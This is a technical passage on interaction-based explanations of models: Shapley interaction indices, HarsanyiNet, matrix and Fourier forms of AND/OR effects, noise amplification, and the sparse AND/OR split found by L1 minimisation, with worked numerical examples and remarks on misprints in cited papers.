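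Unmasking a never lowers this model's output, even though a's score is −1. The negative score offsets pair scores that are too high when only two features are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to k-SII because it can give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output. In their example, each of three features adds 1, and all three together add a further c. They give each feature's k-SII score as 1 − c/3. The correct score is 1 − c/6, which is still negative when c exceeds 6, so their objection holds.

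k-SII and Faith-Shap agree in this table only because the effect has order three. With pairs as the cap, these are the fractions of a larger AND effect that go to each pair inside its set:

| Index | Effect of order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, k-SII | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

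Shapley–Taylor has the smallest fractions in the table because most of its contexts for pairs are nearly blank and so rarely contain the other features required for a large effect.

The best of these indices depends on the model. Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their own index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair reduces the output by 0.2 through poor cooperation. Teams of two to ten people have a positive output, but the full team's output is 0. The Shapley values are therefore all 0, and so are all the Shapley–Taylor scores up to pairs. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule. It is less accurate for one person working alone, where it predicts 0.95 and the true output is 0.

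Faith-Shap does worse on a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two of them are unmasked. The AND effects are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three, which gives each pair a Faith-Shap score of 1 − 1 = 0 and each single feature a score of 1/3, as if the features simply added up. The Shapley interaction index also gives each pair 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call unexpected, but 0 is the correct average of the pair's joint effects. Two features have a joint effect of +1 when the third is absent, because together they reach the majority, and −1 when it is present, because either one is then enough. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0, which at least shows that the features interact.

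Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Their argument concerns scores for single features, but it also applies to interaction indices. Comparing indices by their prediction error on masked inputs still requires choosing how much weight to give each masked input, and Faith-Shap and Banzhaf-style fits use different weights.

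### Shapley values of the running example

The three-word model 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c) has AND effects of 3 for b, 3 for c, 2 for a and b, and −3 for b and c. Its Shapley values are

- a: 2/2 = 1
- b: 3 + 2/2 − 3/2 = 2.5
- c: 3 − 3/2 = 1.5

They add up to 5, the output on the full input. Each is also midway between that word's single-word OR effect (2, 2 and 0) and its single-word AND effect (0, 3 and 3). This happens whenever a model has no AND effects above order two.

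These three numbers alone don't determine the rule. A model with no interactions that adds 1 for a, 2.5 for b and 1.5 for c has the same Shapley values, but it would output 3.5 for a and b together, where the real model outputs 5, and 4 for b and c, where the real model outputs 3. The values also don't show that a adds nothing without b, or that c adds nothing when b is present. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can even score zero while taking part in several interactions, if their signs differ. For example, a word might add 2 alongside one word and subtract 2 alongside another.

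With a cap of two, k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all return exactly the AND effects here, because there are no effects above the cap to redistribute. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for generalized additive models, which are sums of functions of a few features each. If no function in the sum involves more than k features, all three indices of order k recover the sum's terms. The proof requires either that masking replace features without regard to the visible ones or that the features be independent. The indices still recover only AND effects, so the OR between b and c appears as 3, 3 and −3.

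### When an index is better than the AND effects

One advantage of these indices is that they can give a shorter explanation. Ten features have 1,024 AND effects, including the constant, but only 55 index scores for single features and pairs. Twenty features have about a million AND effects and 210 such scores. The difference matters much less if the AND effects are already sparse, since a short list of them loses almost nothing.

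Stability is a better reason. Suppose each of the 1,024 outputs contains an independent error with variance σ². The AND effect of a pair combines four outputs, so its error has variance 4σ². The Banzhaf score of the same pair averages over 256 contexts, each with four different outputs, which reduces the error variance to σ²/64. The AND effect of all ten features combines all 1,024 outputs, so its error has variance 1,024σ².

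High-order effects are also hard to measure when each masked output is itself an average over random replacement values. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single high-order interaction. They could measure a three-way effect precisely and detect a seven-way effect reliably, but no reasonable number of samples was enough to measure the seven-way effect precisely. Using too few samples also produced spurious lower-order effects. When an input has too many masks to run them all, sampling can estimate a low-order index directly, but Thies and colleagues prove that the error of one common estimator grows quickly with order.

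Pair scores can also be easy to interpret. Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain a BERT language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their pair score was +0.818. In a negative review, "appalling" and "waste" had a pair score of +0.357, as one would expect if either word alone produces most of the negative effect.

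An index misleads when the model relies on sets larger than the cap. Suppose four words add 12 to the output, but only when all four are present. With a cap of two, Shapley–Taylor gives each of the six pairs a score of 2 and each single word 0. A model that adds 2 for each pair present gets the same scores. But when only three of the words are unmasked, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 6. Someone editing the prompt to change the model's answer would need to know which kind of model they have.

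One check is to raise the cap and see whether the low-order scores change. They stay the same if the model has no effects above the old cap. Bordt and von Luxburg did this for a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicted income from ten features. When they plotted each person's Shapley value for age against their age, people of the same age had widely scattered values, because each value also contained shares of interactions with that person's other features. The scatter shrank as they raised the cap to two and then four, and at ten the score depended on age alone. However, raising the cap makes the explanation longer, and at the highest cap it is the full list of AND effects.

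### HarsanyiNet

Computing exact Shapley values normally requires the model's output on every masked version of the input. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a network whose AND effects can be read from its internal values.

Each hidden unit in the network corresponds to a set of input features. Features outside the set don't affect the unit, and masking any feature in the set makes the unit zero. The unit outputs a weighted sum of selected units from the previous layer, or zero if the sum is negative or any selected unit is inactive. Its feature set is the union of the selected units' sets. Training determines both the selection and the weights.

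The network's output is a weighted sum of all the hidden units, so a unit with value z and output weight w contributes an AND effect of w·z to its set. Dividing each contribution equally among the features in the set gives the Shapley values. This takes one forward pass through the network plus a comparatively small amount of arithmetic. Sampling methods needed thousands of forward passes on the same networks to get fairly accurate values.

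Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with two versions of ShapNet, an earlier design with the same aim. The shallow version computes exact Shapley values but allows interactions among only a few features. The deep version allows larger interactions, but its Shapley values are not exact.

| Dataset | HarsanyiNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet error in Shapley values |
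|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% | 0.127 |
| TV news commercials | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% | 0.239 |

HarsanyiNet's errors in the Shapley values were between about 0.00000002 and 0.00000012, which is rounding error. For tabular data, Chen and colleagues checked this using every masked version of the input. Images have too many features for that, so they masked only combinations of twelve randomly chosen features and left the rest unmasked. HarsanyiNet's design makes its Shapley values exact, so the smaller check is less of a concern than it would be for an estimate.

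HarsanyiNet's accuracy on photographs is much better than ShapNet's, but ordinary residual networks passed 92% on CIFAR-10 in 2015. The design always masks a feature by setting it to zero, and in the image version the features are locations in an early layer of the network, not pixels. The network has to build an OR from AND effects, and an OR among many features needs many of them. The method also can't explain a model that has already been trained in the usual way. With a HarsanyiNet, however, there is little need to rely on Shapley values alone, because the same forward pass also gives the AND effects used to calculate them.

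## The decompositions in matrix form, and how they treat noise

All the effects and indices described so far are weighted sums of the same 2ⁿ outputs. With those outputs stacked in a column vector v, the two decompositions are matrix multiplications, I_and = T_and v and I_or = T_or v. Li and Zhang set up their computation this way, using two 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrices with entries of 0, +1 or −1. The matrices are the same for every model with the same number of features. Their structure makes it possible to compute the effects quickly, and it also determines how much small errors in the outputs change the effects.

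### Building the AND matrix

With a single feature a, the outputs are v(∅) and v(a), and the AND effects are v(∅) and v(a) − v(∅). The matrix M, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), turns the outputs into the AND effects.

Let T be the matrix that maps outputs to effects for the old features. To add a feature, we list the old subsets first, then the same subsets with the new feature. The effects of sets without the new feature depend only on the first half of the outputs, so T still gives them. By the recursive axiom, the effects of sets with the new feature are T applied to the second half minus T applied to the first. The new matrix therefore has block rows (T, 0) and (−T, T), from top to bottom.

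This is the Kronecker product M ⊗ T, which replaces each entry of M with that entry times T. Repeating the step for all n features gives T_and = M ⊗ M ⊗ … ⊗ M, with n copies of M. For two features it is

| Effect | v(∅) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(∅) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I(a) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I(b) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I(ab) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last row is the pair formula.

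The inverse of M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The n-fold Kronecker product of this inverse has a 1 wherever the column's set is a subset of the row's set and a 0 elsewhere, so multiplying it by the vector of AND effects reconstructs the outputs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues use this fixed binary matrix to treat a network's training as a linear regression on its interactions.

Papers differ on which direction they call the "Möbius transform." *Fourier meets Möbius*, a computer-science paper on fast algorithms for functions of sets, uses the name for the summing direction, from effects to outputs. Interpretability papers usually use it for the opposite direction, from outputs to effects.

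### The OR matrix

The OR formula applies the same alternating signs to v(N∖L) instead of v(L). In the ordering used here, the complement of the first subset is the last, the complement of the second is the second to last, and so on. So one can reverse the column of outputs, multiply by T_and and change every sign. The only entry this gets wrong is the one for the empty set, which comes out as −v(N) and has to be replaced with v(∅). For two features, the result is

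| Effect | v(∅) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_OR(∅) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I_OR(a) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| I_OR(b) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| I_OR(ab) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

### The fast transform

Nobody needs to store these matrices. For ten features T_and has more than a million entries, and for twenty it has about a trillion. The Kronecker form allows one to apply M to one feature at a time. For each feature in turn, every set that contains it has the value for the same set without it subtracted. In the three-word model 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c), this gives

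| | ∅ | a | b | ab | c | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| After a | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| After b | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After c | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The last row lists the AND effects found earlier. Running the same routine on the reversed outputs, then changing the sign and correcting for the empty set, gives the OR effects.

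Half of the sets contain any given feature, so each pass takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions and the whole transform takes n·2ⁿ⁻¹. For ten features that is 5,120 subtractions, whereas applying the formula to each set separately would mean adding up 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) compares this kind of divide-and-conquer method to the fast Fourier transform. Twenty features require about ten million subtractions, which a laptop does in well under a second. Running the model on a million masked inputs takes far longer, so the arithmetic rarely limits n.

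### Noise grows with order

If the outputs have independent errors of variance σ², the AND effect of a pair has variance 4σ², as the comparison with the Banzhaf index showed. In general, the AND effect of k features adds or subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. Each contributes σ² to the variance regardless of its sign, because the weights are squared, so the effect has variance 2ᵏσ². *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* proves this for AND effects, and the same proof works for OR effects, whose rows also have 2ᵏ entries of ±1. For ten features, the standard deviation is √1,024 = 32 times that of a single output.

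This affects counts of salient interactions. With ten features, a threshold of 2% of the distance between v(N) and v(∅), and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1% of that distance, a model with no interactions would show about 26 salient AND effects on average, almost all of order six or higher. Subtracting 26 from published counts wouldn't correct them, because they come from a search that can also absorb small errors in the outputs. But a list of raw AND effects with many large sets may contain little except noise.

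The errors in different effects are not independent. The effect of a set and the effect of that set plus one more feature both use all of the smaller set's outputs, with opposite signs, so their errors have a correlation of −1/√2, about −0.71. Ren, Zhang and colleagues assume the errors are independent to simplify their proof about training, which contradicts the noise model they start from. Their predictions still matched the distribution of interactions over orders in real networks, although they chose the noise level that fitted best at each stage of training.

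Because of these correlations, the errors cancel when one adds the effects back together. However noisy the separate effects are, the sum of all the AND effects is v(N) with only the error in v(N) itself, which has variance σ². A reconstruction can therefore be accurate even when many of its individual effects are meaningless.

A neural network normally returns the same output whenever it gets the same masked input, so it isn't obvious how well independent errors describe it. Replacing the masked features with randomly drawn values would produce roughly independent errors. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) instead attributes the errors to small variations in the data, such as differences in texture, and assumes that these affect each masked input independently. That assumption is doubtful, since two masked versions of one picture share most of their texture. Errors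 reach the high-order effects only if they vary irregularly across the masked inputs. An error common to all the outputs changes only the constant, and an error that is a sum of separate contributions from each feature changes only the constant and the single-feature effects.

Experiments with noisy inputs do show the growth, however. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that when Gaussian noise was added to inputs, the average variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with order. Cheng and colleagues also found low-order interactions more stable under small noise. They tested whether large sets were unstable simply because they take in noise from more features, but the median ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order, so they concluded that this ratio was not the cause. Their result is compatible with amplification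 by the alternating sums, but doesn't establish it.

### The Fourier expansion

The same outputs can also be written as a sum of parity functions. The parity function of a set T is +1 when an even number of its features are unmasked and −1 when an odd number are. The expansion is

v(S) = Σ over T⊆N of (−1)^(|S∩T|) · F(T),

and the Fourier coefficients are

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ over S⊆N of (−1)^(|S∩T|) · v(S).

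In matrix form, this is the n-fold Kronecker product of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by 2ⁿ. Any two different rows agree in half of their positions and disagree in the other half, so they are orthogonal. The rows of T_and are not all orthogonal, since in the 4×4 case the rows for ∅ and a have a dot product of −1.

Each Fourier coefficient is a sum of all 2ⁿ outputs with weights ±1/2ⁿ, so its variance is σ²/2ⁿ whatever its order. This variance is small partly because the coefficients themselves are small. Multiplying them all by √(2ⁿ) gives a fairer comparison because the transform then preserves lengths. The errors in the rescaled coefficients have a total variance of 2ⁿσ², the same as in the outputs, while the errors in the AND effects have a total variance of 3ⁿσ², which is about 58 times as much for ten features.

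Orthogonality also makes it simple to shorten an explanation. Leaving out a Fourier coefficient adds its square to the mean squared error over all masked inputs, so the best explanation with m terms keeps the m coefficients largest in magnitude. Leaving out AND effects of equal size can add different amounts of error. With ten features, omitting a single-feature effect of 1 makes half of the outputs wrong by 1, while omitting a ten-feature effect of 1 changes only the output on the full input.

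### Converting between the two

Let x be 1 when a feature is unmasked and 0 when it is masked. The parity function of that feature is 1 − 2x, and the parity function of a set is the product of these brackets over its features. Multiplying out the brackets turns parities into ANDs, which gives

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over T⊇S of F(T).

Replacing each x with (1 − parity)/2 gives the reverse conversion,

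F(T) = (−1)^|T| · Σ over S⊇T of I(S)/2^|S|.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, derive the corresponding formula for OR effects. For nonempty sets it is

I_OR(S) = −(−2)^|S| · Σ over T⊇S of (−1)^|T| · F(T).

The paper's conversion table wrongly lists the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T) for every set T. The correct factor is (−2)^|T|, which equals −2 only when T is a single feature.

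In the three-word model, the Fourier coefficients are 2.75 for the empty set (the average output), −0.5 for a, −1.25 for b, −0.75 for c, 0.5 for the pair a and b, and −0.75 for the pair b and c. The AND effect of b and c is 4 × (−0.75) = −3, and their OR effect is +3, as before. The single-word coefficients are negative only because an unmasked feature counts as −1 by convention.

Kang and colleagues also show that a feature's Shapley value depends only on coefficients of odd order. In this example, multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives the familiar Shapley values of 1, 2.5 and 1.5.

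Dropping the expansion's terms above a chosen order and converting the remaining terms to AND effects gives the best fit of that order when all masked inputs have equal weight. For 6·(a AND b AND c) and a maximum order of two, this fit is off by 0.75 on all eight masked inputs, while Faith-Shap is off by 1 on six of them and exact on the other two.

### The conversion brings the noise back

Kang and colleagues recommend finding interactions in the Fourier basis, because small errors stay small there, and then deriving AND effects from the result. The conversion alone can't reduce the noise, though. A set of k features has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ supersets, including itself, and the conversion formula multiplies the sum of their Fourier coefficients by (−2)ᵏ. Each coefficient has variance σ²/2ⁿ, so the AND effect has variance 4ᵏ · 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ · σ²/2ⁿ = 2ᵏσ², the same as the direct calculation gives.

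The improvement comes from discarding small coefficients before converting. Suppose there are ten features, and only five of the coefficients that contribute to a pair's AND effect are large enough to keep. The variance of the effect then falls from 4σ² to 16 × 5/1,024 σ², or about 0.08σ². Discarding coefficients helps only if they were close to zero. It can't help for the set of all ten features, because that set's only superset is itself. Its Fourier coefficient is its AND effect divided by 1,024, and the error is divided by 1,024 too.

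The same group had earlier tried to find sparse AND effects directly. *Learning to Understand* proves that the method tolerates noise, but the proof assumes that the noise has the same variance in every measured sum of AND effects. Independent errors in the outputs would make the sums for larger sets much noisier. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise.

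Geneticists also use both matrices to measure how mutations combine. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* builds the AND matrix with the same block rule, for 16 mutations in an RNA molecule. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* describes AND-type effects as measured against one reference sequence, the wild type, and Fourier-type effects as averages over all genetic backgrounds. Both transforms are one-to-one, so neither loses information. The wild type is a natural reference because it is a real, working sequence. A fully masked sentence is a much stranger reference for a language model, which is another reason to be careful with AND effects that depend on nearly blank inputs.

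### Sparsity depends on the basis

An explanation can be short in one basis and long in another. These are the numbers of non-zero terms, including constants, for three rules over k features:

| Rule | AND effects | OR effects | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of k features | 1 | 2ᵏ − 1 | 2ᵏ |
| OR of k features | 2ᵏ − 1 | 1 | 2ᵏ |
| Parity of k features | 2ᵏ | 2ᵏ | 1 |

An AND of k features is a product of k factors of the form (1 − parity)/2. Multiplying them out gives 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients of size 1/2ᵏ. The parity function of all n features has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient, but its AND effects are (−2)^|S|, which are non-zero for all 2ⁿ sets. With ten features, this function outputs only +1 or −1, but the AND effect of the full set is 1,024.

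Parity over two words is quite ordinary in a language model, as "never fails" shows, though parity over ten would be bizarre because masking any one word would reverse the output. An idealised model of the two-word case outputs +1 when both words are present or both are masked, and −1 when only one is masked. This model has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, while its AND effects are a constant of 1, −2 for each word and +4 for the pair. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues found the same signs in a BERT sentiment model, where the two words had strongly negative effects separately and a strongly positive one together.

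The Fourier basis doesn't favour AND over OR, but describing either one takes many coefficients when k is large. The example with five interchangeable adjectives took 31 AND effects or one OR effect, and it takes 32 Fourier coefficients. Anyone who claims that a network has few interactions therefore has to specify the basis.

The highest order is the same in the AND, OR and Fourier decompositions. Each conversion computes a set's coefficient from those of its supersets, so a model with no AND effects above order three has no OR effects or Fourier coefficients above order three either. This limits how much the number of nonzero coefficients can differ between decompositions when each interaction involves few features. Twenty AND effects of order three or less need at most 160 Fourier coefficients, while a single AND of ten features needs 1,024.

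## Learning a sparse split into AND and OR parts

A mixture of AND and OR effects isn't unique, because there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ unknowns, counting a constant in each list, but only 2ⁿ equations. For the three-word model 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c), there are 16 unknowns and eight equations.

From the exact mixtures, Li and Zhang choose the one whose effects have the smallest sum of absolute values.

### The split parameters

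Li and Zhang give each subset S a free number γ(S), which divides the output v(S) into two parts:

v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + γ(S)

v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − γ(S).

The AND formula turns the AND part of the model's output into AND effects, and the OR formula turns the OR part into OR effects. Raising γ(S), written p(S) in earlier work, moves some of the output for S from the OR part to the AND part.

Every choice of γ gives an exact reconstruction, so an exact match with the model is not evidence for a particular γ. The AND effects that apply to a masked input add up to v_and, and the OR effects add up to v_or, because each decomposition can reproduce any function. When we add the two parts, γ cancels and v remains. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* points out that the reconstruction is exact even if the search for a good γ stops early.

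Conversely, every exact mixture corresponds to some γ, so a search over γ covers all of them. Adding up a mixture's AND effects on each masked input gives v_and, and then γ = v_and − v/2.

The factor 1/2 affects only the starting point of the search, γ = 0, where the two parts are equal. If the formulas gave all of v(S) to the AND part instead, γ = 0 would give the pure AND list, but the available splits and the smallest possible total would not change.

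The minus sign in the OR part is essential. With a plus sign in both parts, they would add up to v(S) + 2γ(S), which isn't the model's output. Setting γ(S) = −v(S)/2 would then make both parts zero everywhere, so the sparsest explanation would have no effects. Several papers print the plus sign in an appendix when they add error terms to the formulas. These are *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), the paper on training dynamics by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025). The plus sign must be a misprint, since minimising the printed version would give no effects, and these papers do report effects.

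Two other errors in these papers could carry over into code. The text of *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* omits the minus sign in front of the OR formula, though its pseudocode includes it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the last version of the OR formula uses the outputs for T where it should use those for N∖T. One can catch all of these mistakes by choosing γ at random, leaving out the error terms, and checking that the effects add up to v(S) on every masked input.

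### What the penalty measures

The L1 penalty is the sum of absolute effects,

Σ over S of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|,

and the aim is to find the γ that makes it smallest. The papers call this loss "LASSO-like", after a regression method that uses the same penalty to push most coefficients to zero.

In this setting the penalty has a simple meaning. The full input triggers every AND effect and every OR effect, so all the effects together add up to v(N), whatever γ is. Taking absolute values changes only the negative effects, and it raises the total by twice their size. So

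penalty = v(N) + 2 × (total size of the negative effects).

In the running example, v(N) is 5 and the pure AND list has one negative effect, −3, so the list's penalty is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11.

Since v(N) is fixed, minimising the penalty is the same as minimising the total size of the negative effects. The positive effects shrink by the same amount, so the penalty reduces cancellation between the two. It therefore tends to put each rule in the right list, because a rule in the wrong list takes several terms of alternating sign that mostly cancel.

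In the idealised model of "never" and "fails", the AND effects other than the constant are −2 for each word and +4 for the pair, so their absolute values sum to 8. The best mixture has an OR effect of −2 and an AND effect of +2, which reduces the sum to 4. Either word alone lowers the score, and adding the other restores it. This is arguably a better description than the list of AND effects, but if a programmer had written the model as −2, −2 and +4, the mixture wouldn't recover those numbers.

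A small total also does not guarantee a short list of terms. The identity (a AND b) + (a OR b) = a + b gives two descriptions with the same total. Any blend of the two also has that total, but it has four terms instead of two. More generally, all exact explanations without negative effects have the same penalty, however many terms they have. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* justifies the penalty by Occam's razor, arguing that people usually regard the simplest explanation as the most faithful, but even if one accepts this, the penalty only approximates simplicity.

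### The running example at its optimum

For 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c), the penalty falls from 10 at γ = 0 to 5 with these values:

| Unmasked words | v(S) | γ(S) | v_and(S) | v_or(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| c | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| a, b | 5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| a, c | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| b, c | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| a, b, c | 5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |

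The two parts are 2·(a AND b) and 3·(b OR c), so the formulas recover the planted rule, and every other effect is zero.

No γ can do better, because the penalty is never below v(N) = 5. To see that no other γ does as well, note that a penalty of exactly 5 requires every effect to be zero or positive. We can then go through the outputs:

- With every word masked, the output is 0, so both constants are zero.
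- With only a unmasked, the output is still 0. Positive effects can't cancel, so every effect that a triggers by itself is zero. That removes the single-word effects of a and all OR effects that include a.
- Adding c to a and b leaves the output at 5. Every effect that needs c in addition to a and b is therefore zero, which removes the single-word effects of c and all AND effects that include c.
- What remains is the single-word effects of b, the AND of a and b, and the OR of b and c. With only c unmasked, the output is 3, and the OR is the only remaining effect that applies. So it must be 3.
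- With only b unmasked, the output is also 3. The OR already accounts for all of it, so b has no effect of its own.
- With a and b unmasked, the output is 5, so their AND effect is 2.

The optimum isn't always unique. For a single word, AND and OR mean the same thing, since "all of {a}" and "any of {a}" are both a. An effect of 1 for a can therefore be in the AND list, in the OR list or partly in each without changing the objective. The search starts from an equal split and may well leave such an effect in two halves, so it makes sense to add a word's two effects together before comparing the sum with a threshold. Otherwise, a word whose total effect is 1.5 times the threshold could disappear from both lists, because each half is below the threshold.

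*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* leaves the empty set out of the penalty, so adding the same number to every γ does not change the penalty. Like the other ways of treating v(∅), this choice does not affect the interactions.

### The algorithm

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* gives the fullest pseudocode. Without error terms, the procedure is as follows.

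1. Choose n features and run the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. Store the outputs.
2. Set γ(S) = 0 for every subset.
3. Compute v_and and v_or from the stored outputs and the current γ.
4. Apply the AND transform to v_and and the OR transform to v_or.
5. Add up the absolute values of all the effects.
6. Change γ a little in the direction that lowers this sum.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the sum changes by less than a small preset amount.
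8. Keep the effects whose absolute value exceeds a threshold τ.

The pseudocode runs the model inside the loop, but the outputs never change, so these runs need to be done only once. The rest takes little compute. Step 6 finds the direction by taking the sign of each effect (+1 or −1) and applying the two transforms in reverse, which shows how much each γ contributes to the sum. With ten features, the two forward and two reverse transforms take about 20,000 additions and subtractions per step. The paper reports that calculating all the interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average.

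In the running example, moving γ in a straight line from zero to its best values lowers the penalty steadily from 10 to 5. Halfway, the unwanted effects have all shrunk by half, the AND effect of a and b has grown from 1 to 1.5, the OR effect of b and c has grown from 1.5 to 2.25, and the penalty is 7.5. Gradient steps needn't follow this line, and they tend to overshoot because the slope of an absolute value doesn't flatten near zero. With a fixed step size, an effect that should be zero ends up hovering around zero, and step 8 then removes it.

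Papers set τ in different ways. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* sets it to 5% of the largest effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* rescales the absolute effects to between 0 and 1, then sets τ to 0.1. Others, such as Zhang, Ren and Lou, use a fraction of the distance between v(N) and v(∅).

### A convex problem

Each effect is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the γ values, so its absolute value is a convex function of γ, meaning that the graph between any two of its points never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. The search therefore can't get stuck in a poor solution, although it can stop too early or end at one of several equally good ones. One of these two must explain why different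 starting values of γ led to different interactions in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, which attributes the difference to local minima.

One can also avoid gradient steps altogether. Give each effect I(S) an upper bound t(S), and minimise the sum of the bounds subject to

−t(S) ≤ I(S) ≤ t(S).

At the optimum each t(S) equals |I(S)|, so this problem is equivalent to the original, but its objective and constraints are all linear. That makes it a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. With ten features it has 1,024 γ values, 2,048 bounds and 4,096 inequalities, which is small for such software. An exact solver also sets effects to zero instead of leaving them near it, and it can prove that its answer is optimal.

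The linear program can also produce some sparsity whatever the network's outputs are. There are 2ⁿ equations, and a linear program always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero effects than equations. (Solvers based on the simplex method return such a solution.) With ten features, at least 1,024 of the 2,048 effects can therefore be zero even if the outputs are random numbers. Finding that all but 80 effects are zero would suggest structure in the network, but finding that half are zero would not.

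### Error terms

High-order effects add and subtract so many outputs that small irregularities can swamp them. Li and Zhang therefore allow the explanation to miss each output by a small amount. In the notation of the later papers, each subset gets a second free number δ(S), which is limited to the range from −ζ to ζ:

v_and(S) = (v(S) − δ(S))/2 + γ(S)

v_or(S) = (v(S) − δ(S))/2 − γ(S).

The two parts now add up to v(S) − δ(S), so the effects reproduce each output to within ζ instead of exactly. The algorithm adjusts δ along with γ to lower the penalty, and moves any δ(S) that goes past its limit back to that limit. The problem is still a linear program, and therefore convex. If the outputs consist of a short rule plus irregular errors smaller than ζ, δ can equal the errors, which leaves only the rule.

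The limit is a share of the distance |v(N) − v(∅)|, and the share has varied:

| Source | Year | ζ as a share of the distance | ζ in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | 2023 | 5% | 0.25 |
| *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* | 2024 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Ren, Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | 2% | 0.1 |
| *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* | 2026 | 1% | 0.05 |
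| *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* | 2026 | 2% | 0.1 |

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, also from 2026, describes the procedure without error terms.

The term δ, which these papers describe as removing noise, can also remove small real effects, because the algorithm doesn't distinguish the two and ζ isn't an estimate of how noisy the outputs are. If a word always adds less than ζ to the output, setting δ to the amount it adds deletes the word from the explanation.

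The tolerance can also create effects. The outputs of the running example contain no noise, and without error terms they have a single best explanation. With ζ = 0.25, the effects need to add up to only 4.75 on the full input, so the smallest possible penalty is 4.75. One explanation with this penalty has an AND effect of 2 for a and b and an OR effect of 2.75 for b and c. Another has an AND effect of 1.5, an OR effect of 2.75 and an effect of 0.5 for b alone. Both are within 0.25 of the model on all eight masked inputs. The second explanation gives b its own effect, which the rule does not contain, and that effect is 10% of the distance between v(N) and v(∅), twice the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2%, the same construction gives b an effect of 0.2, or 4% of the distance. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions from an effect only slightly larger than ζ.

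*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* found that its interactions still matched the outputs of two BERT language models after it removed the error terms. This match was guaranteed, because the full set of effects reproduces every output to within ζ.

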